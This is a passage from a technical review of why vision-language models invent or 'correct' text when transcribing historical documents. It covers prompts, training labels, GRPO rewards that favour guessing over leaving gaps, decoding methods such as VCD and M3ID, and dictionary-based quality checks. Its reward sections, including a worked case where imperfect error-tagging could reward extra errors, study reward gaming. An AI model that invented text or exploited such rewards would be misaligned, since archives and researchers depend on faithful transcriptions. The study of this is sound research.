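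Models with a fixed OCR prompt never received the instruction, so not every model necessarily ignored it. The researchers also didn't test the same models without the instruction, so it may have prevented some inventions. Their prompt also identified the page as a typewritten document from the Uruguayan dictatorship. That could help a model read damaged official terms, but it could also suggest what to write where nothing is legible.

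Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro nearly the opposite instruction when they asked it to transcribe the court records directly from images. They told it to take its best guess when unsure instead of marking the uncertainty. It invented text found nowhere in the manuscript in nine of the 20 cases and returned nothing in two. They didn't try a more cautious prompt, so we can't tell how much of the invented text resulted from telling it to guess.

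Farazi and colleagues compared two prompts on a different task. They asked Qwen2.5-VL for details such as the author, title and date of Arabic manuscripts, using the first and last pages of eight books. With a simple prompt, the model filled in every field on all 16 pages, using pieces of the main text. In a second prompt, they forbade this, warned that many pages contained only body text, and required an empty value when the page had no evidence. The model then gave an author on two pages, a title on one and a date on none.

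The researchers had no expert answers to check against, so some of the empty fields may have been mistakes. Still, the instruction clearly changed the model's behaviour. It may be easier to follow than a rule about unreadable words, because a model can detect that a title is missing from a page it reads correctly, whereas to mark a word as unreadable it must detect that its own reading is a guess.

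### Drafts and examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain a draft of the text. Farazi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL lines from handwritten manuscripts along with Tesseract's output and asked it to correct the draft against the image. The character error rate (CER) was 60.6%, compared with 70.4% for Qwen alone and 69.2% for Tesseract alone. When they supplied the draft of a different line, the CER rose to 81.6%. The model had the right image both times, so the wrong draft must have caused the additional errors.

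Even the right draft improved only 36.4% of the lines by more than 1%, and it made 44.2% worse by more than 1%. The overall gain came from longer lines. Results also depended on the script. A draft lowered the CER from 3.8% to 2.6% on clean print but raised it from 63.9% to 75.8% on manuscripts in Maghribi, a North African style of Arabic writing that Tesseract reads badly. Drafts seem to help when enough of their words are right for the model to check the rest against the image.

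Unlike a draft or a description, example images with correct transcriptions can show a model how particular letters look as well as which words are likely. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition*, Ayllon, Gandia and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) put such pairs in the prompts of several VLMs, without further training. They tested the models on six collections of handwriting, from a ninth-century Latin manuscript to modern English, and drew the examples either from the same collection or from others. Results varied with the examples chosen. Adding more examples made very bad results less likely, but didn't match the best results from a smaller, well-chosen set. The researchers identified the best sets by checking the output against correct transcriptions, which an archive wouldn't have for pages it still needs to transcribe.

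## Do training targets teach models to guess?

Telling a model not to invent text has had mixed results, perhaps because training encouraged it to guess. Document models are trained in two or three stages, each of which can reward a good guess. They first learn to predict text, then to transcribe pages from labelled examples. Many recent models also go through a third stage, in which their transcriptions are scored and training favours the higher-scoring ones.

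### Predicting text without a page

Developers train the decoder's language model mainly by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which they also use later for transcription:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, i)$$

Each *t*ₖ is a token of the correct text and *i* is the image. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. In the first stage there is no image, so every prediction is a guess from context. The decoder gets most of its language prior in this stage.

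Some developers deliberately maintain the language prior. DeepSeek-OCR's training data was 70% OCR data, 20% general images and 10% plain text. Wei and colleagues included the plain text to preserve the model's language ability.

### Labels that match the likely word

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on page images paired with their transcriptions, called labels. Most printed words are spelled normally, so reading the letters and predicting the word usually produce the same output.

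Reading a predictable word also reduces the loss very little. If the model gives "problem" a probability of 50% from context alone, reading the word perfectly can reduce the loss by at most 0.69. For seven random lower-case letters, the best guess without the image has a loss of 7 × ln 26, or 22.8, and only reading the letters can reduce it. Training on ordinary text therefore does much less to teach the model to check every letter, although names and numbers help somewhat.

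The source of the labels also matters. Nougat was trained on scientific papers paired with their LaTeX source, and many PDFs contain a text layer that records the characters on the page. LaTeX source and text layers normally preserve the author's typos. Scans often have no reliable text layer, so developers may use a larger model to write the labels. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to label most of its 267,962 fine-tuning pages.

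If the larger model corrects a typo when it writes the labels, the smaller model is trained to produce the correction. If the larger model corrects the typo in 60% of the labels, the loss is lowest when the smaller model gives the corrected word a probability of 60%. A program that always picks the most probable word will then correct the typo every time. But if only 5% of the labels contain the correction, the smaller model should learn to copy the typo. Nobody seems to have measured how often GPT-4.1 made such corrections, so this cause is plausible but not demonstrated.

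Some developers check training labels for invented text and corrected typos. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) had a second VLM compare each label with the page, using rules that forbid both. The checker is also a VLM, so it may miss the same errors.

Poznanski and colleagues avoided mismatched labels in the third stage of olmOCR 2's training by making new pages. Claude Sonnet 4 rebuilt real pages as HTML, and a program rendered the HTML as images. The label still matched the new image even if Claude misread the original. But if Claude corrected a typo, the typo disappeared from both the label and the image, so the smaller model lost a chance to practise copying it.

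### A complete label for a smudged word

Labels for damaged pages often include words that nobody could read from the image alone, for example when developers blur a clean page and keep its text. A training set might contain 100 identical smudges, labeled "form" 70 times, "farm" 20 times and "firm" 10 times. The table shows the average loss for three sets of probabilities, treating each word as one token.

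| form | farm | firm | "illegible" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1.49 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1.40 |

The first row has the lowest possible loss. Any probability the model gives to "illegible" raises the loss, because no label contains that word. The third row shows that the loss also penalizes overconfidence, so this training should teach the model to give "form" a probability of only 70%.

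The transcription doesn't show that uncertainty, because a program that picks the most probable word writes "form" all 100 times. Programs that sample words at random can come close to this. olmOCR, for example, starts at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between words to the tenth power, so odds of 3.5 to 1 for "form" over "farm" become about 276,000 to 1.

The problem is the labels rather than the loss, because the same loss would teach the model to output "illegible" for a smudged word if most such words were labeled that way.

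A bug in olmOCR gives some direct evidence that training examples matter. The program that loaded the training data skipped every blank page, and the resulting model invented text when given one. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall benchmark score stayed at 78.5. They don't report how often the new model invented text on blank pages, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the fix helped. It does show that an overall benchmark score can miss this kind of failure.

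### When a blank scores the same as a wrong word

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several transcriptions of a page, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For olmOCR 2, Poznanski and colleagues generated 28 transcriptions per page and scored each by the share of tests it passed. One kind of test checks that a certain phrase appears exactly as printed, so a transcription fails whether it has a wrong word in the phrase or a gap.

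Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a right word earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns *p* on average and a blank earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument for language models in general. If a wrong word instead costs *c* points, guessing pays only when:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

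| Chance the guess is right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, wrong word costs 1 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0 |

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each transcription with others of the same page by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose eight transcriptions differ only in one smudged word, which two get right, four get wrong and two leave blank. If wrong words and blanks score the same, the two right transcriptions receive +1.73 and the other six receive −0.58. The guesses, right and wrong together, average +0.19 while the blanks receive −0.58, so training favours guessing even though most of the guesses were wrong.

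Scores based on edit distance can be even worse for a model that leaves out a word it can't read or marks it as illegible. If the label is "form", writing "farm" counts as one edit, leaving the word out counts as four, and writing "[illegible]" counts as 11. According to Rangapur and colleagues, Infinity-Parser, another document model, was trained with a reward that included edit distance.

Giving credit for blanks also has risks. Rangapur and colleagues found that an empty page could earn a quarter of the total if a scoring rule returned a middling score when it had nothing to compare, so they made such rules return zero in that case. Their reward has 34 components, including penalties for repetition and unfinished tables, but none gives credit for marking an unreadable word. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes rewards for accurate parsing and good answers to questions, and a penalty for overlong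 or repetitive output, but no reward for admitting uncertainty.

### Does reinforcement learning make guessing worse?

The scoring argument shows what a model would gain by guessing, but not how much reinforcement learning increases guessing. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of guessing, because the recogniser that Sabir and colleagues trained on exact labels learned which letters were likely without it.

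In *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026), reinforcement learning mainly improved tables and formulas and added little on old scans, which suggests that it had little effect on damaged text. This is probably because the training pages were clean renderings with few unreadable words.

olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2 had the highest share of restored words among their errors on FaithC4's scrambled text. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a reward that builds on olmOCR's tests, so both models were trained with similar rewards. But Lee and colleagues didn't test either model before its reinforcement learning, and both were first trained on labels from other models or sources, which could have had the same effect.

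Rewarding accuracy can also reduce guessing if guessing usually gives wrong answers to the training questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on questions that require looking at an image, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The model then relied less on what the text alone suggested, and part of the gain carried over to questions from new sources. The researchers had frozen the vision encoder, so the decoder must have learned to use the information it already received better. It is unknown whether this would work for transcription.

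Benchmarks may also push models toward guessing, because developers use them to decide which models to release. Gardella and colleagues point out that many OCR benchmarks consist mostly of clean modern pages, on which a model may score higher by exploiting regularities in language.

### Rewarding a model for leaving a gap

Experiments with text-only questions show that giving a model credit for admitting uncertainty can change its behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model then declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The scoring rule favoured declining, since declining every question would have earned full marks, but the model still answered 44.8% of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning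 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for declining could greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to OCR in *Seeing is Believing?*. They built KIE-HVQA, a set of questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with 2,000 training and 400 test examples. They blurred or covered some of the characters needed for the answers and classed the characters as clear, partly hidden or unrecognisable. The model should copy the clear characters, copy the partly hidden ones and mark them as such, and leave a space for the unrecognisable ones.

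For part of the data, He and colleagues showed each damaged character to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a separate crop and asked whether it was visible, and people settled disagreements. Cropping was a good choice because it kept the judges from using the rest of the word to work out the character.

He and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples, then used GRPO with separate rewards for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. To calculate each reward, they divided the edit distance between the output and the correct string by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. If the correct string was empty, an empty output scored 1 and anything else scored 0.

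One of their examples is the word "Beautiful" with the "ti" fully covered. A reader can easily supply the missing letters, but under this scheme the correct answer leaves a gap for them. The full word differs from that answer by two edits over nine characters, so it scores 0.78 instead of 1.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
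| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained Qwen, fine-tuning only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained Qwen, with GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The trained model beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by about 28 points. Fine-tuning accounts for 22 of these and GRPO for the other six. He et al. call the gain an improvement in hallucination-free accuracy, but the scores measure how closely strings match, not how many answers contain invented text.

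Much of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which would be very strange if the test mainly measured reading. Only the trained model had practised sorting characters into these classes.

When GRPO rewarded only the clear characters, the model scored 44.15 on unclear ones, compared with 57.25 after fine-tuning alone. If GRPO started from that fine-tuned model, training with this reward undid some of what the model had learned about unclear characters. This is the most direct evidence here that a badly chosen reward can make a model worse at handling damaged text. But the score may have dropped because the model stopped listing unclear characters properly, not because it invented more of them.

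The training barely affected ordinary reading: scores on three parts of OCRBench changed by two points at most. But it probably wouldn't stop a model from changing "prbolem" to "problem". Lee and colleagues note that KIE-HVQA tests whether a model recognises that evidence is missing, while FaithC4 tests whether it ignores evidence that is still there.

### Marking guesses instead of preventing them

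In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) blame guessing on post-training that emphasises accuracy. Their model still guesses, but it tags the words it rates as unreliable.

This approach treats "Beautiful" differently than KIE-HVQA does. If the model can reliably fill in the covered letters from context, it should write the whole word without a tag. Someone who needs to know which letters are visible on the page would prefer a gap in place of the covered ones.

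To create the first training examples, the researchers had a model transcribe damaged pages, compared its output with the correct text, and put tags around its errors. They then used GRPO. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the reward as:

$$R = \max\{0,\; (1 - e) + \lambda\,\eta\,e\,F_\beta\}$$

Here *e* is the error rate, the constant λ is 0.9, and *F*<sub>β</sub> measures how well the tags match the errors, from 0 to 1. The factor η is normally 1 but drops to 0.5 when the lengths of the output and the correct text differ too much. With 20% errors, a transcription scores 0.80 without tags and 0.98 with perfect tags.

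The researchers kept λ below 1 so that the model wouldn't learn to make errors and get credit for tagging them. When they set λ to 1, the tag score rose but word accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.7%.

Paper Notes says that a λ below 1 makes every extra error lower the reward, but this is not always true when the tags are imperfect. If a model gets ten words wrong on a 100-word page and tags only one of them, with no tags on correct words, its reward is 0.932 at the default β of 0.5. If it makes ten more errors and tags them all, the reward rises to 0.955. The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its accuracy was almost the same as the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 84.0%.

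On 2,048 damaged test images, the model's tags had an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.205 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.163 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model tagged about 62% of the wrong words, and the F1 implies that about three-quarters of its tags were correct. At that rate, on a 1,000-word page with 160 wrong words, about 60 of the wrong words would have no tag.

The results may not apply to archival documents. The researchers made the test images by adding blur, noise and other damage to text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly well-known old books. The language model was probably trained on many of these books, so its guesses may be better than they would be on unpublished records.

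### Training on misspellings and random strings

Neither approach directly teaches a model to copy a clear but unlikely word. The obvious way is to train it on pages with misspellings or random strings, using labels that reproduce them exactly. Lee and colleagues didn't try this with FaithC4, and there seems to be no published test of whether it reduces rewriting.

Training on random strings would probably push the model strongly toward reading each letter, because context can't reduce its loss on them. Training on misspellings would probably also raise the probability the model gives to typos. Like an instruction not to correct anything, this would make the model more likely to copy real typos, but also more likely to write "prbolem" for a smudged "problem".

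Diplomatic transcriptions, which preserve the original spelling, are a natural source of unusual words. Training on them doesn't guarantee faithful copying. Vesalainen and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lines of eighteenth-century text, and it still changed "Antient" to "Ancient". Such material is also a small part of some training sets. Historical manuscripts and magazines made up only 2.3% of the pages that Rangapur and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

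## Can a change in decoding make the model rely more on the image?

Retraining a model takes data, computing power and access to its weights. Some researchers instead change how the program chooses each token, without changing the model. Several of their methods run the model twice, once with the page image and once with a distorted image or none, and favour the tokens that the original image makes more likely.

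### Subtracting the model's guess

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, visual contrastive decoding (VCD). At each step, the program scores every token as follows:

$$\text{score}(t_k) = (1+w)\log P(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}, i) - w\log P(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}, i')$$

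Here *i'* is a copy of the image with random noise added, and *w* sets the strength of the subtraction (1 by default). Leng and colleagues wanted to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a photograph. One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana. As they add noise, "black" becomes less probable, and "yellow" and "green" become more probable. The noise therefore makes the model rely more on its expectations, and the subtraction penalises tokens that are probable because of those expectations.

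M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual Information Decoding) removes the image altogether for the second prediction. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, found that the image had less influence on each new token as a caption grew longer, while invented objects became more common. They therefore made the subtraction stronger with every token:

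$$\text{score}(t_k) = \log P(t_k \mid \dots, i) + w_k\,\bigl[\log P(t_k \mid \dots, i) - \log P(t_k \mid \dots)\bigr], \quad w_k = e^{\lambda k} - 1$$

The dots stand for the text so far, and the bracketed term is the token's image gain. At the preferred setting, λ = 0.02, the weight is 0.22 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 50 and 6.4 after 100.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to a reading *t* if we treat it as a single token:

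$$\frac{P(t \mid i)^{1+w}}{P(t)^{w}} \propto P(i \mid t)^{1+w}\,P(t)$$

The prior keeps its original weight, but the visual evidence counts 1 + *w* times. In the earlier example, the image favoured "prbolem" by 1,000 to 1 and the prior favoured "problem" by 10,000 to 1. With *w* = 0.5, the visual odds become about 31,600 to 1, so "prbolem" is favoured overall by about 3 to 1. If the program always picks the highest score, this is equivalent to giving the prior a weight of 1/(1 + *w*). The method therefore supplies the adjustable weight that VLMs otherwise lack.

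Subtraction can't recover letters that never reached the decoder. The visual odds between two possible readings are then 1 to 1, and raising them to any power leaves them unchanged. Subtraction also risks making the model transcribe a smudged "problem" as "prbolem", as does instructing it not to correct anything.

### A choice between three names

Suppose a page reads "Peres" and the model considers three candidates, each a single token. The numbers are invented, and other names share the remaining probability. With *w* = 1, the VCD score is equivalent to squaring a candidate's probability given the clear image, then dividing the result by its probability given the noisy image.

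| Candidate | Clear image | Noisy image | Clear² ÷ noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | 60% | 90% | 0.4 |
| Peres | 30% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Pcres | 1% | 0.001% | 10 |

Ordinary decoding produces "Perez". The subtraction ranks "Peres" above "Perez", as intended, but it ranks "Pcres" above both. The model gave "Pcres" only a 1% chance even with the clear image, but its chance without a clear image was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a large score.

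*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that subtraction helps the right token against a wrong one only if the clear image raises the right token's log-probability by more than the wrong token's. Here the clear image multiplies the probability of "Peres" by 6 and that of "Pcres" by 1,000.

Leng and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a filter that removes every token whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the top token's. The cutoff in the example is 6%, so the filter removes "Pcres" and "Peres" wins. But if a speck of dirt made the first "e" look more like a "c" and raised "Pcres" to 8%, it would pass the filter and win easily. And if the page really said "Perez" in faint ink and produced the same probabilities, the method would replace the right name with "Peres".

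The filter also prevents VCD from choosing a token when the model favors another by more than 10 to 1. "Prbolem", at exactly 10 to 1 against, is on the borderline. M3ID has a stricter safeguard that turns off the subtraction whenever the top token's probability exceeds a threshold, which Favero and colleagues set at 30%. They added it because words such as "of" are often both predictable and correct. With "problem" at 91%, M3ID would leave the error uncorrected. As designed, both methods therefore mainly change choices the model is unsure about, but a model may be quite confident when it rewrites a clear misspelling.

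Without such limits, subtraction can suppress correct but predictable text. When Favero and colleagues raised λ to 0.1, the captions mentioned 45.5% of the objects in the photographs, down from 53.5% with ordinary decoding. For example, a caption might mention a dog on a leash but omit the man holding it. In transcription, the equivalent error would be misreading the most ordinary words.

### Doubts about the gains on photographs

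Favero and colleagues reported that M3ID cut the share of invented objects in one model's captions from 7.4% to 5.5%, and Leng and colleagues reported gains for VCD on several tests. More recent work questions how much of such gains comes from the subtraction. Chen and colleagues switched the filter on and off in four methods, including VCD, and found that the filter itself reduced the number of invented objects. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) also attributes the gains in free-form descriptions to the filter.

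Chen and colleagues found that VCD made the model answer yes more often when asked whether an object was in a picture, but barely changed its overall accuracy. The model correctly answered yes for 76.6% of the objects that were there, up from 74.4%, and wrongly answered yes for 10.4% of those that weren't, up from 8.1%.

The filter matters less in transcription. Leng and colleagues chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the filter prevented the occasional very unlikely choice. OCR programs usually take the most probable token, which always passes the filter. In that case the filter alone would change nothing, so any effect of VCD must come from the subtraction.

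### Opposite results in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested both methods on scans of Ancient Greek pages and Arabic lines. They used the three VLMs for which they could get predictions with and without the image. The table shows the change in median CER, in percentage points, compared with the same model without subtraction.

| Model | VCD, Greek | VCD, Arabic | M3ID, Greek | M3ID, Arabic |
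|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95 | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50 | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +1.31 | +0.55 | +2.30 | not completed |

M3ID helped both Qwen models in Greek but harmed them in Arabic. VCD helped them in Arabic and had no clear effect in Greek. Neither method helped olmOCR-2. VCD worsened its output on 79 of the 90 Greek pages, and the other two changes were too inconsistent to distinguish from chance.

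M3ID's Greek result for Qwen3-VL-8B is less certain than its other results. M3ID improved 59 pages and made 30 worse, but the 95% interval for the typical change runs from a fall of 2.73 points to a rise of 0.23. The researchers also ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, so a few results should look significant by chance.

The experiment's version of M3ID differs from the original in two ways. It caps the weight at 0.5, which the weight reaches after about 20 tokens. Some cap was necessary because the original formula gives a weight of about 22,000 after 500 tokens, which would leave the prior with practically no influence. But the cap also keeps the strength of the subtraction constant for almost all of a Greek page of about 190 words. This version also omits the original's confidence threshold, so it changes the scores of confident predictions too. The experiment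 therefore mainly tests steady subtraction, and the threshold might have prevented some of the harm in Arabic.

A ban on repetition may also explain part of the difference between the languages. Karamolegkou and colleagues stopped the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens, both in the M3ID runs and in the runs they compared them with. Qwen3-VL-2B's vocabulary has only 769 tokens that fit Greek text, so many Greek words must take three or more, and the ban may leave the model unable to write a common word twice on the same page. It should do much less harm on an Arabic line of about ten words. M3ID's gains in Greek may therefore come partly from repairing damage the ban caused, and they don't show that M3ID beats ordinary decoding without the ban.

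Image gain doesn't explain the pattern either. We might expect subtraction to help most where the wrong words depend less on the image than the right ones do. But M3ID helped in Greek, where Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words had a higher median gain than its correct tokens, and did harm in Arabic, where they had a lower one. These medians compare words at different places on the page, whereas the outcome depends on the gains of the printed word and its rival at the same place. Until someone measures those, archives can't use image gain to decide when to use M3ID.

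Karamolegkou and colleagues ran these methods only on real scans, not on their pages of shuffled letters. A lower CER in this test could mean, for example, that a model got more accents right but still rewrote just as many words.

### Allowing only one script

A traditional engine can't output a Latin letter if its alphabet is Greek. Karamolegkou and colleagues imposed a similar limit on VLMs by blocking every token with a character from another script. They allowed spaces and some punctuation, but they blocked digits to keep the models from copying page numbers or getting stuck in loops.

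In Greek, the restriction raised the median CER by 12.0 points for DeepSeek-OCR and by 57.5 to 74.7 points for the other four VLMs. One likely reason is that it left few usable tokens. Qwen3-VL-2B had 4,197 tokens left for Arabic but less than a fifth as many for Greek. Many models also build rare characters from fragments that aren't characters by themselves, and a filter that examines one token at a time may block those fragments. This would likely affect Greek letters with several accents.

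In Arabic, the restriction changed the median CER of four VLMs by no more than 0.19 points, but raised DeepSeek-OCR's by 79.2 points. DeepSeek-OCR kept 3,426 tokens, about the same share of its vocabulary as the other models kept, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference. It also had the most usable tokens in Greek, at 862.

The script restriction could have helped only a little, since no VLM wrote Latin letters in more than 2.7% of the Arabic lines. Such a restriction also can't prevent a model from replacing the printed word with a likelier one, because both words normally use the same alphabet.

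### Correcting the text without the page

Karamolegkou and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B correct each system's finished transcription, giving it three example corrections but not the image. This significantly reduced errors for four of the seven systems in Greek. Tesseract improved most, with its median CER falling by 0.90 points. When Qwen3-VL-8B corrected its own transcriptions, the median CER fell by only 0.02 points.

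In Arabic, the same procedure made six of the seven systems significantly worse. Kraken, the most accurate system, was harmed most. Its median CER rose by 4.50 points from 3.1%, and the corrector damaged 2,298 of its lines while improving 185. An accurate transcription has fewer errors to fix and more correct words to damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kraken was also among the most accurate systems in Greek and improved there. The difference may be partly because the corrector could use a whole page of context in Greek but only one line in Arabic.

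This method adds a second round of guessing from the language prior, so it doesn't make the transcription depend more on the image, even where it lowers the CER. It can fix an obvious misreading such as "ereate", but not a plausible one such as "delete".

### Moving attention back to the page

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, designed a method specifically for OCR. They built a dataset, GlitchText, to study how models recite familiar text instead of reading it, and found that models relied less on the image as the output grew longer. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in captions.

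Some decline is harmless. The more of a page a model has transcribed, the better it can predict the next word, so the image adds less information even for a model that reads perfectly. A decline on random letters would be more worrying, since earlier letters don't help predict later ones.

PAR stands for Positional Perturbation and Attention Recycling, and its two parts work during generation without any training. The first part alters how the model represents position. Many decoders use rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. PAR adds structured noise to the rotation angles, which presumably makes it harder for the model to continue a familiar passage in its memorised order. When the second part detects signs that the model is overconfident in a likely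 continuation, it shifts attention to the important regions of the image.

Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduced CER by 12%, that it helped particularly on long texts, and that the models still did well on standard benchmarks. A 12% relative reduction would lower a CER of 5% to 4.4%, so most of the errors would remain.

Shu and colleagues' method for signs in photographs also uses attention. They first compared the layers of two VLMs on cases where the model had answered wrongly. They measured how strongly each layer favoured the wrong token over the right one by applying the model's final output step to that layer's internal state. Layers with more attention on the text in the picture favoured the wrong token less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 on three benchmarks.

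Their method has two steps:

1. **ZoomText** finds the text. It takes the 128 vision tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question, then drops those whose attention changes little between the first layer and the last, on the assumption that they are background.
2. **Grounded Layer Correction** finds the layer that attends most to the remaining tokens. It then mixes that layer's internal state into the last layer's, at a weight of 10%.

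On TextHalu-Bench, this raised the score of a small Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey, another small VLM, from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text less well, improved by only 0.6 points. On six other benchmarks, none of the three models lost more than 0.1 points. The low weight seems to matter, because completely replacing the last layer's state made results worse on every benchmark.

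For comparison, Shu and colleagues asked the models to check their first answers against the image, which raised TextHalu-Bench scores by no more than 0.3 points. They also fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 pictures with inserted, deleted or swapped letters, which is close to training on misspellings. Scores rose by only 1.0 point for Mini-Monkey and 0.8 for Qwen. These small gains are discouraging, but TextHalu-Bench mixes several kinds of error, so rewriting could have fallen more than the scores show.

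The method may not work as well on documents. On a sign, the text occupies a small part of the picture, and much of the difficulty is finding it. A scanned page may have 3,500 vision tokens, most of them covering text, and 128 tokens are less than 4% of the total. The program would have to find each new line as the transcription advanced, but ZoomText searches only once, before the model starts to write.

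### Cost, access and harm

| Method | Extra work | Access needed | Effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | A second prediction for every token, from a noisy image | Token scores at every step | From 2.95 points better to 1.31 worse (CER) |
| M3ID | A second prediction for every token, without the image | Token scores at every step | From 1.73 points better to 7.76 worse (CER) |
| Script restriction | Very little | Token scores at every step | From 0.19 points better to 79.2 worse (CER) |
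| Text-only correction | A language model rewrites the text | The finished text | From 0.90 points better to 4.50 worse (CER) |
| Shu and colleagues' method | About a third more time | The model's internal states | From 3.9 points better to 0.1 worse (benchmark scores) |

The CER figures come from the Greek and Arabic scans, and the last row comes from questions about pictures, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The scans also don't show how much harm the methods would do on clean modern print, where an ordinary VLM makes few errors for subtraction to correct.

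*YARD* (2026) points out that methods such as VCD need two largely independent runs through the model, and proposes a way to obtain the degraded prediction with less computation. On a dense page, M3ID's second run should already take less computation than VCD's because it leaves out thousands of vision tokens. Favero and colleagues suggest processing both runs together, which saves time but takes more memory. Shu and colleagues' method adds almost all of its extra time before the first token, so the delay would matter less for a long transcription than for a short answer. However, storing attention from every layer takes much more memory when the image is a full page.

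Access to the model is the more basic obstacle. Although anyone can download the weights of LightOnOCR and DeepSeek-OCR, Karamolegkou and colleagues couldn't test VCD or M3ID on them because the software didn't provide usable predictions without the image. PAR and the method from Shu and colleagues need even deeper access, since they change calculations inside the model. Someone who sends pages to a commercial service and gets back only text can use none of these methods except text-only correction.

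## Which automatic checks stop working when errors are real words?

Some errors will remain with any decoding method. Because archives have no correct transcription to compare the output with, libraries have long used programs that estimate quality from the OCR output alone. Most of these programs look for strings that are unlikely to be real language, so they tend to miss errors that are real words.

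### Looking words up in a dictionary

The National Library of Luxembourg has about 102,000 historical newspaper issues with old OCR text, and it needed to decide which parts to process again with a newer engine. Schneider and Maurer (2021), in *Rerunning OCR*, describe a program that judges each block of text by its year of publication and three measures of the text itself:

- how much of the text consists of dictionary words
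- how common its three-letter sequences are in the language
- how many words break one of nine rules for spotting garbage, such as having six consonants in a row

One of their sample lines is the German question "Welche Pferde sehen so gut von hinten wie von vorn?" (which horses look as good from behind as from the front). The old engine wrote "gnt" for "gut", so dictionary words make up 38 of the line's 41 letters, a score of 93%. If a VLM instead wrote "stehen" (stand) for "sehen" (look), every word would be in the dictionary and the line would score 100%, the same as a perfect transcription. "Stehen" also consists of common letter sequences and breaks none of the garbage rules.

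In an earlier pilot, the library compared the old and new engines' output by the share of characters that were in dictionary words. If the new engine were a VLM, this measure would favour it even where it had replaced a rare word that the old engine read correctly.

A dictionary check can also flag the right transcription and pass the wrong one. If a page contains the typo "prbolem", a spelling checker flags the faithful copy and accepts "problem". Similarly, if an old page has "Antient", a modern dictionary flags that spelling and accepts "Ancient". Word lists cause further false alarms in some languages. According to *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016), plain word lists don't suit Finnish, because its words take so many endings that a program has to analyse their structure first.

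Springmann, Fink and Schulz (2016), in *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models*, reduced the problem of old spellings with a measure they call lexicality. For each output word, their program finds the most probable modern form and counts the edits between the two, ignoring known differences in historical spelling. The Latin "judicare" counts as correct because it differs from the modern "iudicare" only in one of these known ways, while the misreading "judicarc" counts as one error. But a misreading that is itself a real word needs no edits, so it also counts as correct. The word list that Vesalainen and colleagues used, taken from eighteenth-century sources, contained many of the wrong words that both TrOCR and Qwen produced.

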